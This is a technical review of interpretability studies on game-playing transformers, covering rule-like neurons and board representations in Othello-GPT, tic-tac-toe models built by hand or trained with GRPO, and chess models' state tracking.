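In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed that the network computes the board using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. This is a large collection of independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends their analysis.

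The main example is a neuron in the second layer. It activates when the latest move was a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied, and it then pushes b4, c4 and d4 towards "yours". This is often correct. If the move on a4 flanked b4 and c4 against a disc on d4, all three squares now belong to the player who just moved, who is the opponent of the player about to move. But the neuron's activation doesn't depend on who owned the discs. If the move flanked discs in another direction and left b4 and c4 unchanged, the neuron pushes them towards the wrong owner, and later layers have to correct the error.

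The neuron responds to this pattern only on these squares. Probes also showed that the estimates for individual squares moved back and forth during the first five layers. Both observations are consistent with the model using a collection of imperfect rules that sometimes contradict each other.

The second half of the network has neurons that detect legal moves. In symbols, a move on an empty square $m$ flanks $n \ge 1$ discs in direction $d$ if

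$$\mathrm{yours}(m+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathrm{yours}(m+nd) \wedge \mathrm{mine}(m+(n+1)d).$$

Each choice of $m$, $d$ and $n$ gives one pattern, and an 8 × 8 board has 1,036 patterns. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that each respond to patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of them, with F1 scores above 0.99. Coverage was 90.6% with an F1 threshold of 0.9 and neurons that respond to patterns for more than one move included.

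The true coverage may be higher, because the total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for moves on the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start. Only the other 960 can make a move legal. If no neuron covers the 76 impossible patterns, the two figures rise to about 81% and 98%.

Switching off these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average and barely affected other moves, so the network must have other ways of identifying most legal moves. In the last layer, switching off similar neurons raised the probability by 15 points. Those neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because the best prediction for random games gives every legal move the same probability.

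### Why an algorithm can look like a bag of rules

One objection is that any fast parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks. On an ordinary computer, a program can find legal moves by looping over squares, directions and distances, checking one pattern at a time. A machine that made all the checks at once would have a separate component for each pattern and no visible loop, even though it followed the same rule.

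A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but nothing in its design makes it apply the same weights to every square of the board. It therefore has particularly little opportunity to reuse a check across the board, and needs some separate components for a diagonal ending on a1 and a diagonal ending on b1. For this reason, a neuron that handles only one part of the board is weak evidence that the network lacks a general rule.

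A better test is whether a short description can generate the whole collection. The flanking formula is such a description for the pattern neurons, since it generates all 960 patterns. A network that reliably detected all of them would be applying the full rule, so calling its neurons "heuristics" would be misleading.

The objection is less convincing for the a4 neuron, because its rule is sometimes wrong and no correct description of Othello would include it. But approximation makes sense here, because computing exactly which discs a move flips requires the previous board, which isn't ready in the early layers. The network can estimate the flips from the latest move and the occupied squares, then correct the estimate once better information is available. With only eight layers, there may be no practical alternative. Lin and colleagues did not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside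 the heuristics.

### Copying colours from earlier turns

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites a mechanism, described by Maar in 2025, that doesn't fit the picture of separate local rules. Each position in the move list already has a partial estimate of the board for that turn. Maar suggested that the attention heads that follow one player's moves copy disc colours from earlier estimates to the current one.

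The mine/yours coding complicates this slightly, because a disc that was "mine" one turn ago is "yours" now if it hasn't flipped. A head that attends to every second turn can handle this easily, because the positions it reads either all use the current labels or all use the reversed ones. The heads also tend to give recent turns more weight, and they copy colours more strongly from turns on which a disc flipped. The result is roughly the colour each disc had after its last flip.

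At move 19 of one game, the network represented d3 as "yours" until the second layer's attention changed it to "mine", mainly using information from move 16, when d3 had last flipped. This doesn't require a finished board from the previous turn, so it avoids the depth problem. Several imperfect estimates from earlier turns can together correct an error in the current one.

Maar tested the idea on 64,000 games by keeping only the "mine", "yours", "flipped" and average-activation directions in the residual stream. With this reduced input, the attention layers gave the same owner as in a normal run for 81.8% of discs. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, turn and square. Guessing between two owners would give around 50%, so the copying circuit explains much, but far from all, of what these heads do.

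A second experiment tested whether individual neurons compute the flips. Maar defined a set of rules, each specifying the disc at the end of a flanked row, the direction of the row and the number of discs to flip. Maar counted a neuron as following a rule if its average activation was sufficiently higher when the rule applied. For each move, Maar then replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except for the neurons whose rules applied. If the neurons left unchanged computed the flips, the network should still have updated the right discs.

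Maar's test gave results no better than setting every neuron to its average value, except in later layers, where it left many neurons untouched. This is mild evidence against a simple version of the heuristics account, in which a few identifiable neurons perform each flip. The evidence is only mild because Maar tried one family of rules and could not exclude a programming error. The neurons the test left active may also depend on others that it switched off.

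### How many neurons follow rules

Lin and colleagues found their a4 rule by hand. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a series of yes/no questions about the content of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each tree was trained on 6,000 games and used at most four questions per prediction.

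In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They did better than sparse linear regression and an older method for learning rules. The count is probably too low because the trees were limited to four questions. Flanking $n$ discs involves $n+2$ conditions, so a tree of this depth can fully check a row of two opposing discs but not three.

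The study then replaced rule-like neurons in several layers at once with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, sharply reduced accuracy. The sixth and seventh layers were the most sensitive. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves.

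A more precise test used two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. Either pattern makes a move on the square legal. The study set the neurons matched to one pattern to zero, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did:

| Effect on the legal move | Matched pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Matched pattern, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
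|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern. The paper's summary describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger, but this holds only for the strictest measures on the 48 outer squares, which the researchers separated out after finding weaker results near the centre. Across all 60 squares, the average fall in probability was less than twice as large for the matched pattern.

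Even with the neurons for the right pattern turned off, the move kept at least 10% of its original probability in 71% of cases. The paper concludes that its explanation leaves out other mechanisms. The network may spread each check over many neurons, including some that no short decision tree can describe.

### Sparse features on a smaller board

A single neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, which makes it hard to describe with one rule. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these computations by representing the residual stream with a few active features from a large set. A transcoder similarly learns to reproduce an MLP's effect using features of which only a few are active at a time.

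Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained both kinds of network on a model of 6 × 6 Othello. The model had six layers and a residual stream of 128 dimensions, and learned from about 5.7 million random games. Its top $N$ moves agreed with the legal ones 99.62% of the time. Each sparse network had 8,192 possible features. A feature with input $z_i$ had the activation

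$$h_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where training set a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature and penalised the number of active ones. With any one of these networks in place, the model's agreement with the legal moves stayed above 99.2%. The features therefore retained nearly everything the model needed.

Zhang then fitted a decision tree to predict when each feature was active, using about 700 yes/no facts about the game. The table shows the share of features that a tree matched with an F1 score above 0.99 or above 0.90:

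| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| Second | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| Third | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| Fifth | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| Sixth | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang concludes that early layers contain simple facts and later layers contain complex, distributed representations. Many first-layer features represent simple facts, such as "no one has played on square 19". But the steady decline across layers depends on the strict threshold. At the looser threshold of 0.90, the transcoder's last layer scores higher than its third, fourth or fifth. Zhang discounts many of these looser matches because they come from deep trees that people can't easily understand.

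Another difficulty is that the list of 700 facts includes counts of legal moves, so a tree can describe a feature as "at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves". A researcher then knows when the feature is active, but not how the model computed the number of legal moves. Zhang found that more powerful classifiers rarely helped, and that 13% to 20% of features probably represent something missing from the list.

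These results seem to conflict with the earlier decision-tree study, which found the most rule-like neurons in the sixth and seventh of eight layers. The studies' different standards for a match probably explain part of the conflict, since explaining 70% of a neuron's variation is much easier than reaching an F1 score of 0.99. The earlier study also excluded the last layer from its replacement tests because simple rules described it poorly. Neurons in early layers may mix several simple facts that sparse features separate.

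Zhang also changed individual features during a single 32-move game. In one test, the latest move was on square 32, and Zhang swapped the activations of the features for a move on 32 and a move on 18. The probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while the probability of the move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The model evidently used these features to identify the latest move.

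Changing the board was less successful. Zhang switched off nine fifth-layer features that indicated an opposing disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%, and switching off an unrelated feature had no such effect. But the probability of the moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%, so much of the information about the disc was apparently stored elsewhere in the model. In another test, switching off one second-layer feature raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%, so that feature had been making the prediction worse. Rules that work on average but fail in some positions would be expected to do this. All these tests come from the same game, so they can't show how common either result is.

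Other studies have had mixed success with sparse features. According to Zhang, *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) found features for the stability of discs in the 8-layer model. A 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues cite, found only 9 of 180 board-state features with sparse autoencoders. Linear probes can read the board almost perfectly, so failing to find a sparse feature is poor evidence that the network lacks the information.

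### Are heuristics an alternative to a world model?

Beckmann and Queloz ask whether Othello-GPT exploits superficial statistics or maintains an internal board, and they take the evidence to favour the board. Most of the rules that Lin and colleagues found fit that conclusion because they compute a board or read one, although a bag of heuristics can sound like evidence for superficial statistics. The a4 neuron writes to the directions for b4, c4 and d4, and the pattern neurons respond to the discs on particular squares. Neither would make much sense in a network that predicted legal moves directly from the move sequence, without computing a board.

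A world model here means an internal board that the network uses to choose its output, and any kind of computation can produce it. The formal definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg requires a simple map from the activations to the board, but it does not require the network to compute those activations in a simple way. A network can therefore use heuristics to compute a world model, and for most of the game the evidence supports both descriptions of Othello-GPT.

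Rules and an internal board become competing explanations when a rule predicts legal moves without using the board. The late-game results suggest that this happens, since the network can compute the legal moves before it computes the discs that make them legal. At that stage, an internal board explains only part of the network's output. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), whose evidence comes from a model that navigates a map, recommends looking for several complementary strategies instead of one self-contained world model in a single layer. This also describes Othello-GPT better, since it tracks which squares are occupied in its first layer, estimates disc colours over several layers, and may use shortcuts near the end of the game.

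How the board is computed also affects how reliable it is. A program that replays the game is as reliable in a strange position as in a familiar one, but a board assembled from thousands of learned corrections may fail when several rules are wrong at once, even if it is 99.6% accurate on ordinary games. Researchers could test this by collecting games in which the a4 neuron and others like it indicate the wrong owner, then checking whether later layers correct the board. If the errors persist and the illegal moves match the incorrect board, the heuristics caused the mistakes, but the network is still computing its moves from a board. If the moves remain legal while the board is wrong, the network must be computing them another way.

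## Tic-tac-toe models followed through training

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a person can choose, by hand, the weights of a transformer that predicts its legal moves perfectly. Such a network shows what a trained model has to learn, which makes it easier to see which parts the model learned and in what order. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes an earlier example, a small transformer that predicts a simple sequence and whose weights were all assigned by hand in an evening.

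### A network with hand-set weights

The network reads a start token followed by the cells played so far, numbered 1 to 9 as before. It should spread its probability evenly over the empty cells, or put all of it on a "game over" token if someone has won or the board is full. One attention layer and one MLP are enough for this.

Each cell's token vector has a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the other eight. The position vector adds a coordinate $\pi_s$, which is $+1$ on X's turns, $-1$ on O's turns and 0 for the start token. One attention head uses the same query everywhere and a key proportional to $\pi_s$, so that its attention score for position $s$ is $\beta\pi_s$. If $\beta$ is large, nearly all its attention goes to X's moves, in equal shares. The head copies the nine cell coordinates of the moves it attends to, and its output for cell $c$ is

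$$a_c = \begin{cases} 1/n_X & \text{if X holds } c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $n_X$ is the number of marks X has made. A second head uses the score $-\beta\pi_s$ and produces the same record for O, $b_c$, in separate coordinates. Before O has moved, this head attends to the start token, which contributes nothing.

The two outputs contain the whole board, but as averages instead of counts, because attention weights always sum to one. For example, after the moves 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, X has won with 1, 2 and 3, and O holds 4 and 5. The values of $a_c$ along the line 1–2–3 add up to $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, and the values of $b_c$ along 4–5–6 also add up to $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, although O has only two marks there. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore treat both lines as wins.

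The solution is to let the threshold depend on the turn. The number of marks each player has made follows from the turn number, so the position vector can supply $1/n_X$ and $1/n_O$ (using 1 for a player who has not moved yet). For each line $\ell$, the MLP then has two neurons:

$$w_\ell^X = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c \in \ell} a_c - \frac{2.5}{n_X}\Big), \qquad w_\ell^O = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c \in \ell} b_c - \frac{2.5}{n_O}\Big).$$

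Each neuron is positive only if its player has more than 2.5 marks in the line, which means all three. In the example, X's neuron for 1–2–3 has the value $1 - 2.5/3 = 1/6$. O's neuron for 4–5–6 would have $1 - 2.5/2 = -1/4$, which the ReLU turns into 0. Eight lines and two players require 16 neurons.

The final linear map can use the scores

$$\text{score}(c) = -200\,(a_c + b_c), \qquad \text{score(game over)} = -20 + 400\sum_\ell (w_\ell^X + w_\ell^O).$$

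| Situation | Empty cells | Used cells | Game over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game in progress | 0 | −50 or lower | −20 |
| Someone has won, with cells left | 0 | −50 or lower | 30 or higher |
| Full board | – | −40 or −50 | −20 or higher |

A token that scores 20 higher than another is almost 500 million times as likely, so the tokens with the highest scores in each row have practically all the probability. Empty cells have the same score, so they are equally likely. The model doesn't need a separate neuron for draws, because "game over" has the highest score once every cell is full.

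The residual stream needs only 31 coordinates: nine for the latest move, nine for each player's marks, three for facts about the turn and one for detected wins. The design leaves out layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each part of a layer. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on how transformers work internally, this step can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies. That factor would not change which win detectors are active, because it scales both sides of each comparison equally.

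An even smaller design is possible if games stop at a win, because only the player who has just moved can have completed a line. One head can gather that player's marks by attending to every second turn, counting back from the latest one, and the MLP then needs only eight win detectors. This is the tic-tac-toe version of the mine/yours coding in Othello-GPT.

Playing well takes more than predicting legal moves. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a tic-tac-toe network with programmed weights that never loses, whether it moves first or second. Its program needed 80 entries, or 1.8% of the 4,520 unfinished positions. The figure was 13.6% for a small version of Dots and Boxes, in which players draw the edges of a grid and claim the boxes they complete. One reason for the difference is that completing a box is sometimes a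 mistake, while completing a line in tic-tac-toe wins the game. A legal-move predictor for tic-tac-toe needs no such entries, because the same few formulas work in every position.

### AlphaToe and the fifth move

AlphaToe is a one-layer transformer trained on tic-tac-toe move lists, which its author described in an informal post in 2025. Nobody appears to have replicated it, so its results are best treated as a single detailed example. Its training compares each prediction with the exact distribution $q$ over legal moves and "game over", not with the single next move in a record, so the loss after a list of moves $h$ is

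$$-\sum_m q(m \mid h)\,\log p(m \mid h).$$

With random play, $q$ assigns equal probability to every legal move, and it assigns all probability to "game over" when the game has ended. The hand-built network predicts the same distribution. With this target, the model does not have to infer from many separate games which moves are possible.

One of AlphaToe's attention heads spreads its attention evenly over all earlier moves until five moves have been played. From then on, it separates the two players. The timing makes sense because nobody can win before the fifth move, when X makes its third mark. For the first four moves, the legal moves depend only on which cells are full, and an even average over the earlier moves is enough to determine which ones are. The hand-built network separates the players from the start, but this doesn't help until the fifth move.

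The author traced the switch to the head's query weights with singular value decomposition, a method that splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. If $x_t$ is the vector at the current position and $q_t = x_t W_Q$ is the query, the decomposition is

$$W_Q = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_i$, and each $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of one part. The attention score for an earlier position $s$ with key $k_s$ then becomes

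$$q_t \cdot k_s = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x_t \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot k_s).$$

In each term, $x_t \cdot u_i$ depends on the current turn and $v_i \cdot k_s$ depends on the earlier move. The term separates the players if $v_i \cdot k_s$ is positive for one player's moves and negative for the other's. The term acts as a switch if $x_t \cdot u_i$ is close to zero for the first four moves and large afterwards. A researcher can therefore look for a strong part of the query weights whose $u_i$ responds to later turns and $v_i$ distinguishes odd moves from even ones.

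In a one-layer model, the switch has to work through the query. The relative attention that a head gives to two earlier moves $s$ and $r$ is

$$\frac{a_{ts}}{a_{tr}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot (k_s - k_r)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The keys come directly from the token and position vectors of the earlier moves, so they stay the same for the rest of the game. If the ratio changes between the fourth and fifth moves, only the query can have caused the change. The singular-value analysis is therefore useful because it can identify the direction responsible. Removing that direction would test the explanation directly, since the model should then miss wins but still avoid used cells.

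The AlphaToe project did not train board probes, which could show whether the model computes who owns each cell before the task requires it. Unless another head separates the players, evenly spread attention should let a linear probe find which cells are occupied during the first four moves, but not who owns them, as in an untrained network. From the fifth move, the probe should also be able to find the owners. Probing a network this small is feasible, since Hazineh and colleagues linearly decoded the board even from an Othello model with one layer and one head. A student project brief from Trinity College Dublin proposes looking for a board representation inside a tic-tac-toe transformer, but it gives no results.

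### Learning not to repeat a cell, then learning to see wins

AlphaToe learned not to repeat a cell at the first large drop in its loss. It learned to detect wins later, between about epochs 350 and 600 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

The post gives a figure of 44% for the period before the first drop, but it is unclear whether this is an error rate or an accuracy. Some arithmetic favours an error rate. A model that ignores the history and picks one of the nine cells at random will choose a used cell with probability $t/9$ after $t$ moves. Averaged over nine turns, this is

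$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=0}^{8}\frac{t}{9} = \frac{4}{9} \approx 44.4\%.$$

The figure changes somewhat if games stop at a win. In random games, this model would make an error in 38% of unfinished positions, or 45% of all positions counting finished games, where any cell it predicts is wrong. An accuracy of 44% would be worse than blind guessing by all three counts. However, the post may have used a stricter measure of accuracy, such as whether the whole predicted distribution was right, so this comparison does not settle the question.

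There are good reasons for the model to learn about used cells first. The rule against replaying a used cell matters in every position after the first move. In random play, about 65% of games end in a win before the board is full, but the model has to detect the win in only one position in each of these games. Such positions make up about 7.5% of the total. A model can also reduce its loss on them without examining any lines, by learning how often games end at each turn. In random games that reach a given move, the chance that the move wins is 9.5% for the fifth move, 9.7% for the sixth, 32% for the seventh and 36% for the eighth. A model that had learned only these rates would give "game over" roughly the same probability on every board with the same number of marks, which would be easy to check in a copy saved at that stage of training.

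Win detection also requires two parts that are of little use alone. The attention layer has to separate the players' marks, and the MLP has to combine the right three cells. Without line detectors, the model can use ownership only crudely, for instance by assigning X a higher chance of having won when X holds the centre. Line detectors can't work properly if the two players' marks are mixed together. This may explain why AlphaToe took so long to learn the second rule, although the loss curve alone can't confirm it.

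The hand-built network shows that one layer is sufficient, and AlphaToe needed only more training. If training had stopped between the two stages, the model would have avoided used cells but missed wins, and someone might have concluded that one layer was too few. The model's average loss would not have revealed which rule was missing, even when compared with the lowest possible loss.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a transformer that also learned to make legal moves in stages. It first learned to move its own pieces instead of its opponent's, then to produce a single legal move, and later to give high probability to all legal moves. It reached each of the last two stages on familiar kinds of board before unusual ones. Most of the change came early in training, and the model then slowly approached near-perfect accuracy.

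A model can also appear to detect wins when it has learned something easier. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) uses the Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame data set, which has 958 finished boards on which a model must decide whether X has won. A transformer baseline reached 80.9% accuracy on ordinary boards but only 60.5% on boards chosen so that their spatial statistics contradicted those of the training boards. The transformer had evidently relied on where marks tend to be in won games, either alongside completed lines or instead of them. A test of AlphaToe at different stages of training should therefore include boards on which X holds cells typical of wins but has no line, and boards on which X has a line through less typical cells.

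### Language models that see the board

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, followed three language models through training on tic-tac-toe. The models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, had already learned from large amounts of text. The prompt described the current board, and the model wrote out some reasoning before giving its move.

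The researchers trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several answers to the same prompt and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In one set of runs the models had to give any legal move, and in another the best one. Rewards also depended on using the required answer format. Training lasted 2,240 steps, or three passes through the data, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 300 steps.

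Nagar and Tan's models can read the owner of each cell in the prompt, whereas AlphaToe and Othello-GPT receive only moves. AlphaToe has to combine the order of the moves with the cells to determine who owns each one. By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, an internal record of the cells in Nagar and Tan's models would not count as learned, because a simple map can extract it from the input. These models may also have encountered tic-tac-toe in their earlier training. The study can therefore show what a model computes from a board given in the prompt, and how reinforcement learning changes this, but not whether a model constructs a board from a list of moves.

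The table gives accuracy in percent. For the scores before training, the researchers forced the models to use the required format, so a model did not lose points for formatting its answer wrongly. In the last column, the prompt showed the board as a grid of text characters instead of describing it in words.

| Model | Legal move, before | Legal move, after | Best move, before | Best move, after | Legal move, after, text grid |
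|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.7 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 75.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 26.8 | 56.3 | 0.4 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.2 | 36.4 | 8.0 | 27.3 | 33.9 |

Only the largest model learned legal moves well. A player choosing a cell at random would make a legal move on about 40% of unfinished boards, so the Llama model's 36.4% is no better than chance. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Replacing the symbols X and O with random characters lowered its legal-move accuracy from 100% to 96.5%, and drawing the board as a grid lowered it to 65.6%. With both changes, it fell to 54.5%.

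The 1.5-billion-parameter model's skill did carry over to complete games. Nagar and Tan made models play each other and counted an illegal or unreadable move as a forfeit. The untrained version forfeited 121 of its 160 games, while the trained version forfeited none of its 154.

### Finished boards from the first checkpoint

The 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised finished games with 97.8% accuracy at the first checkpoint, after 300 steps, whereas its choice of moves improved gradually. This is nearly the reverse of AlphaToe, which learned to detect wins last. The language model did not have to infer who owned each cell, and it may already have learned what a winning line was. The result doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise finished games during those 300 steps or could do so beforehand. Some of the best-move runs also started from a model already trained on legal moves.

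Nagar and Tan describe a completed line as visible in the prompt, and take the early result as a sign that GRPO strengthens the model's use of such cues instead of teaching it to search ahead. Identifying a win from the visible marks still takes some computation, though much less than looking several moves ahead.

Raw accuracy can also mislead when a researcher follows a model's choice of moves. On boards with at most two legal moves, the 1.5-billion model chose a best move 83.1% of the time, compared with 63.6% on boards with at least five. But a random legal move would be a best move 76.0% of the time on the first kind of board and 39.2% on the second. Nagar and Tan corrected for this with the share of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieved:

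$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

This gives about 30% for boards with few moves and 40% for boards with many, so the model had gained less on the positions that seemed easier.

The model's good moves did not always come with a correct description of the board. In one position, it completed a row for X by playing the centre cell, but wrote in its reasoning that it was winning along a diagonal, which it could not complete. In another, it wrote that the board was full when four cells were empty, then played a legal corner move that left X free to complete the middle column.

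### Strategy and symmetry

Nagar and Tan trained linear probes on the residual stream at the end of the prompt. They scored the probes by AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for a middle layer of the 1.5-billion model:

| Property | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
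|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whether legal play can reach the board | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shared pattern in a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Similarity of rotated and reflected boards | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The symmetry test compared activations directly to see whether those for rotated or reflected versions of a board were more alike than those for unrelated boards from the same stage of the game. A more powerful nonlinear probe raised the scores for the strategic situation only to 0.75 before training and 0.73 after it. The model's play improved greatly, but none of the tested properties became easier to read. Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO only changed which of these concepts were most prominent, without adding or removing information about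 them.

Two measurements suggest that whose turn it is became less prominent during training, but only one suggests that the stage of the game became much more prominent. Nagar and Tan processed the activations with sparse autoencoders trained on general web text, then used t-SNE to arrange the boards on a two-dimensional map. On the map's main axis, a statistic for how well the stage of the game separated the boards rose from 274 to 2,330, while the same statistic for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316. As a simpler check without the map, they found the direction in which the raw activations varied most and calculated how much of the variation along it each property explained. The share for the turn fell from 0.151 to 0.062, but the share for the stage of the game stayed near 0.20.

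The weak scores for strategy also have limited meaning, because the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that the probes would miss anything the model computes while writing. For example, the model could identify a threat partway through its reasoning and use it to choose a move.

Nagar and Tan also tested for symmetry in the model's behaviour. A model that treated rotated and reflected boards as the same position should choose corresponding moves on them 100% of the time. In the runs that mixed related boards between training and test data, the moves corresponded in 60.5% of pairs where each board had a single best move. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model does not use symmetry.

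That conclusion seems too strong. The model found the best move on 62.1% of boards that had only one. If its mistakes on the two boards of a pair were independent, it would be right on both in 39% of pairs, and matching mistakes would raise the rate of agreement by a few points. The observed rate, 60.5%, is much higher. Part of the difference may arise because related boards are equally difficult, but the model seems to treat them more alike than the comparison with 100% suggests.

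### Impossible boards and copied activations

Whether a board is reachable is the clearest example of information that probes can find in the models but the models do not act on. Nagar and Tan collected 5,000 arrangements of marks that legal play can't produce. Probes separated them from legal boards with an AUC of 1.00 at every layer, and could do so even before GRPO. Yet the trained models still gave ordinary moves on these boards.

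Much of this information is simple. In legal play, X has either as many marks as O or one more. Only 568 of the 14,205 unreachable boards satisfy this condition, so if the 5,000 boards are all different, at least 88% of them must have the wrong number of marks. The 568 have other faults, such as a completed line for each player. Nagar and Tan balanced their collection across kinds of violation, so it should include some of these boards, and a perfect score suggests that the activations distinguish them too.

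It is less surprising that the models kept playing, since their training never rewarded them for rejecting a board and the prompt asked for a move. Nagar and Tan acknowledge in an appendix that the result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models have learned the rules. Cao and colleagues study a related gap between activations and behaviour in Othello by testing whether a model's illegal moves can be detected from its activations.

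To find out which activations affect the move, Nagar and Tan used 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing mark. Each board had one best move, which was different for the two boards in a pair. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one board, but replaced the activations at the answer position with those from the other board. Replacing the activations after layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Replacing them after layer 13, 17 or 21 did not change its choices.

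The board may still matter in the middle layers despite the failure there. As with some failed edits to Othello-GPT, later layers could still read the original board from the positions that the researchers left unchanged.

The success at layer 25 may also have come from transferring a chosen move rather than a board, because activations so late in the network may already contain that move. Nagar and Tan tried to rule out simple disruption by copying activations from unrelated boards, which transferred those boards' moves in only 12 of 100 cases. This is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but the last three layers may suppress a transferred move that makes no sense on the original board. The Othello edits are easier to interpret because the researchers changed a single disc and the network still had to compute which moves became legal.

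## Other games and altered rules

Othello-GPT's synthetic training games are random, each token names one square, both players can see the whole board, and the rules never change. Researchers have trained similar networks on games that lack some of these features, and the results help show which parts of the Othello findings depend on those features. These networks receive only a written record of play, whereas chess engines such as Leela receive the board itself.

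### Asking a chess model where the pieces are

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with the GPT2-small design on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 human chess games. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, with one token per square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5.

This notation makes it possible to test a network without a probe. A researcher adds a starting square to a partial game and looks at the next token. In one position, White's bishop on f1 can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the network predicts g1, it has probably lost track of which piece stands on f1, because bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has probably missed the pawn there. The table shows how often the top prediction was a legal destination, in percent, after games of 51 to 100 moves:

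| Network and prompt | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, piece that moved next | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Full history, any movable piece | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Last 50 tokens, piece that moved next | 69.5 | 86.0 | 95.8 |
| LSTM, piece that moved next | 60.2 | 73.8 | 93.4 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that keeps a running summary of the game and can't access individual past moves. The paper gives identical scores on all five measures for the 50-token network and an unrelated design at 200,000 games, so the 95.8% may be a copying error.

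In chess, the current position and a few extra facts, such as castling rights, determine the legal moves. A network whose attention is limited to 50 tokens per layer could therefore succeed by passing the position along, since each layer lets information travel another 50 tokens. Its lower scores suggest that these transformers depend partly on looking up old moves directly.

Toshniwal and colleagues also inserted the letter of the moving piece into a random share of training moves, which let them prompt a network with "N" to name the square of a knight. Trained on 200,000 games, the network named a correct square 100% of the time for the kind of piece that moved next and 99.6% for other kinds. With 15,000 games, these figures fell to 91.3% and 89.3%. The extra letters also raised the legal-destination score from 74.0% to 88.4% with the smallest data set, but did not improve it with the largest.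 The network can evidently locate pieces not involved in the next move, but it may do so only when prompted, because it can attend to the whole game again as it processes the prompt.

### A board learned from human chess games

Researchers had struggled to recover the board from the Othello model trained on championship games, which could have been because humans played the games or because there were too few of them. Karvonen (2024) suspected the amount of data in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained an 8-layer network with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer one with 50 million on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the Othello set. The networks read ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, and made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively.

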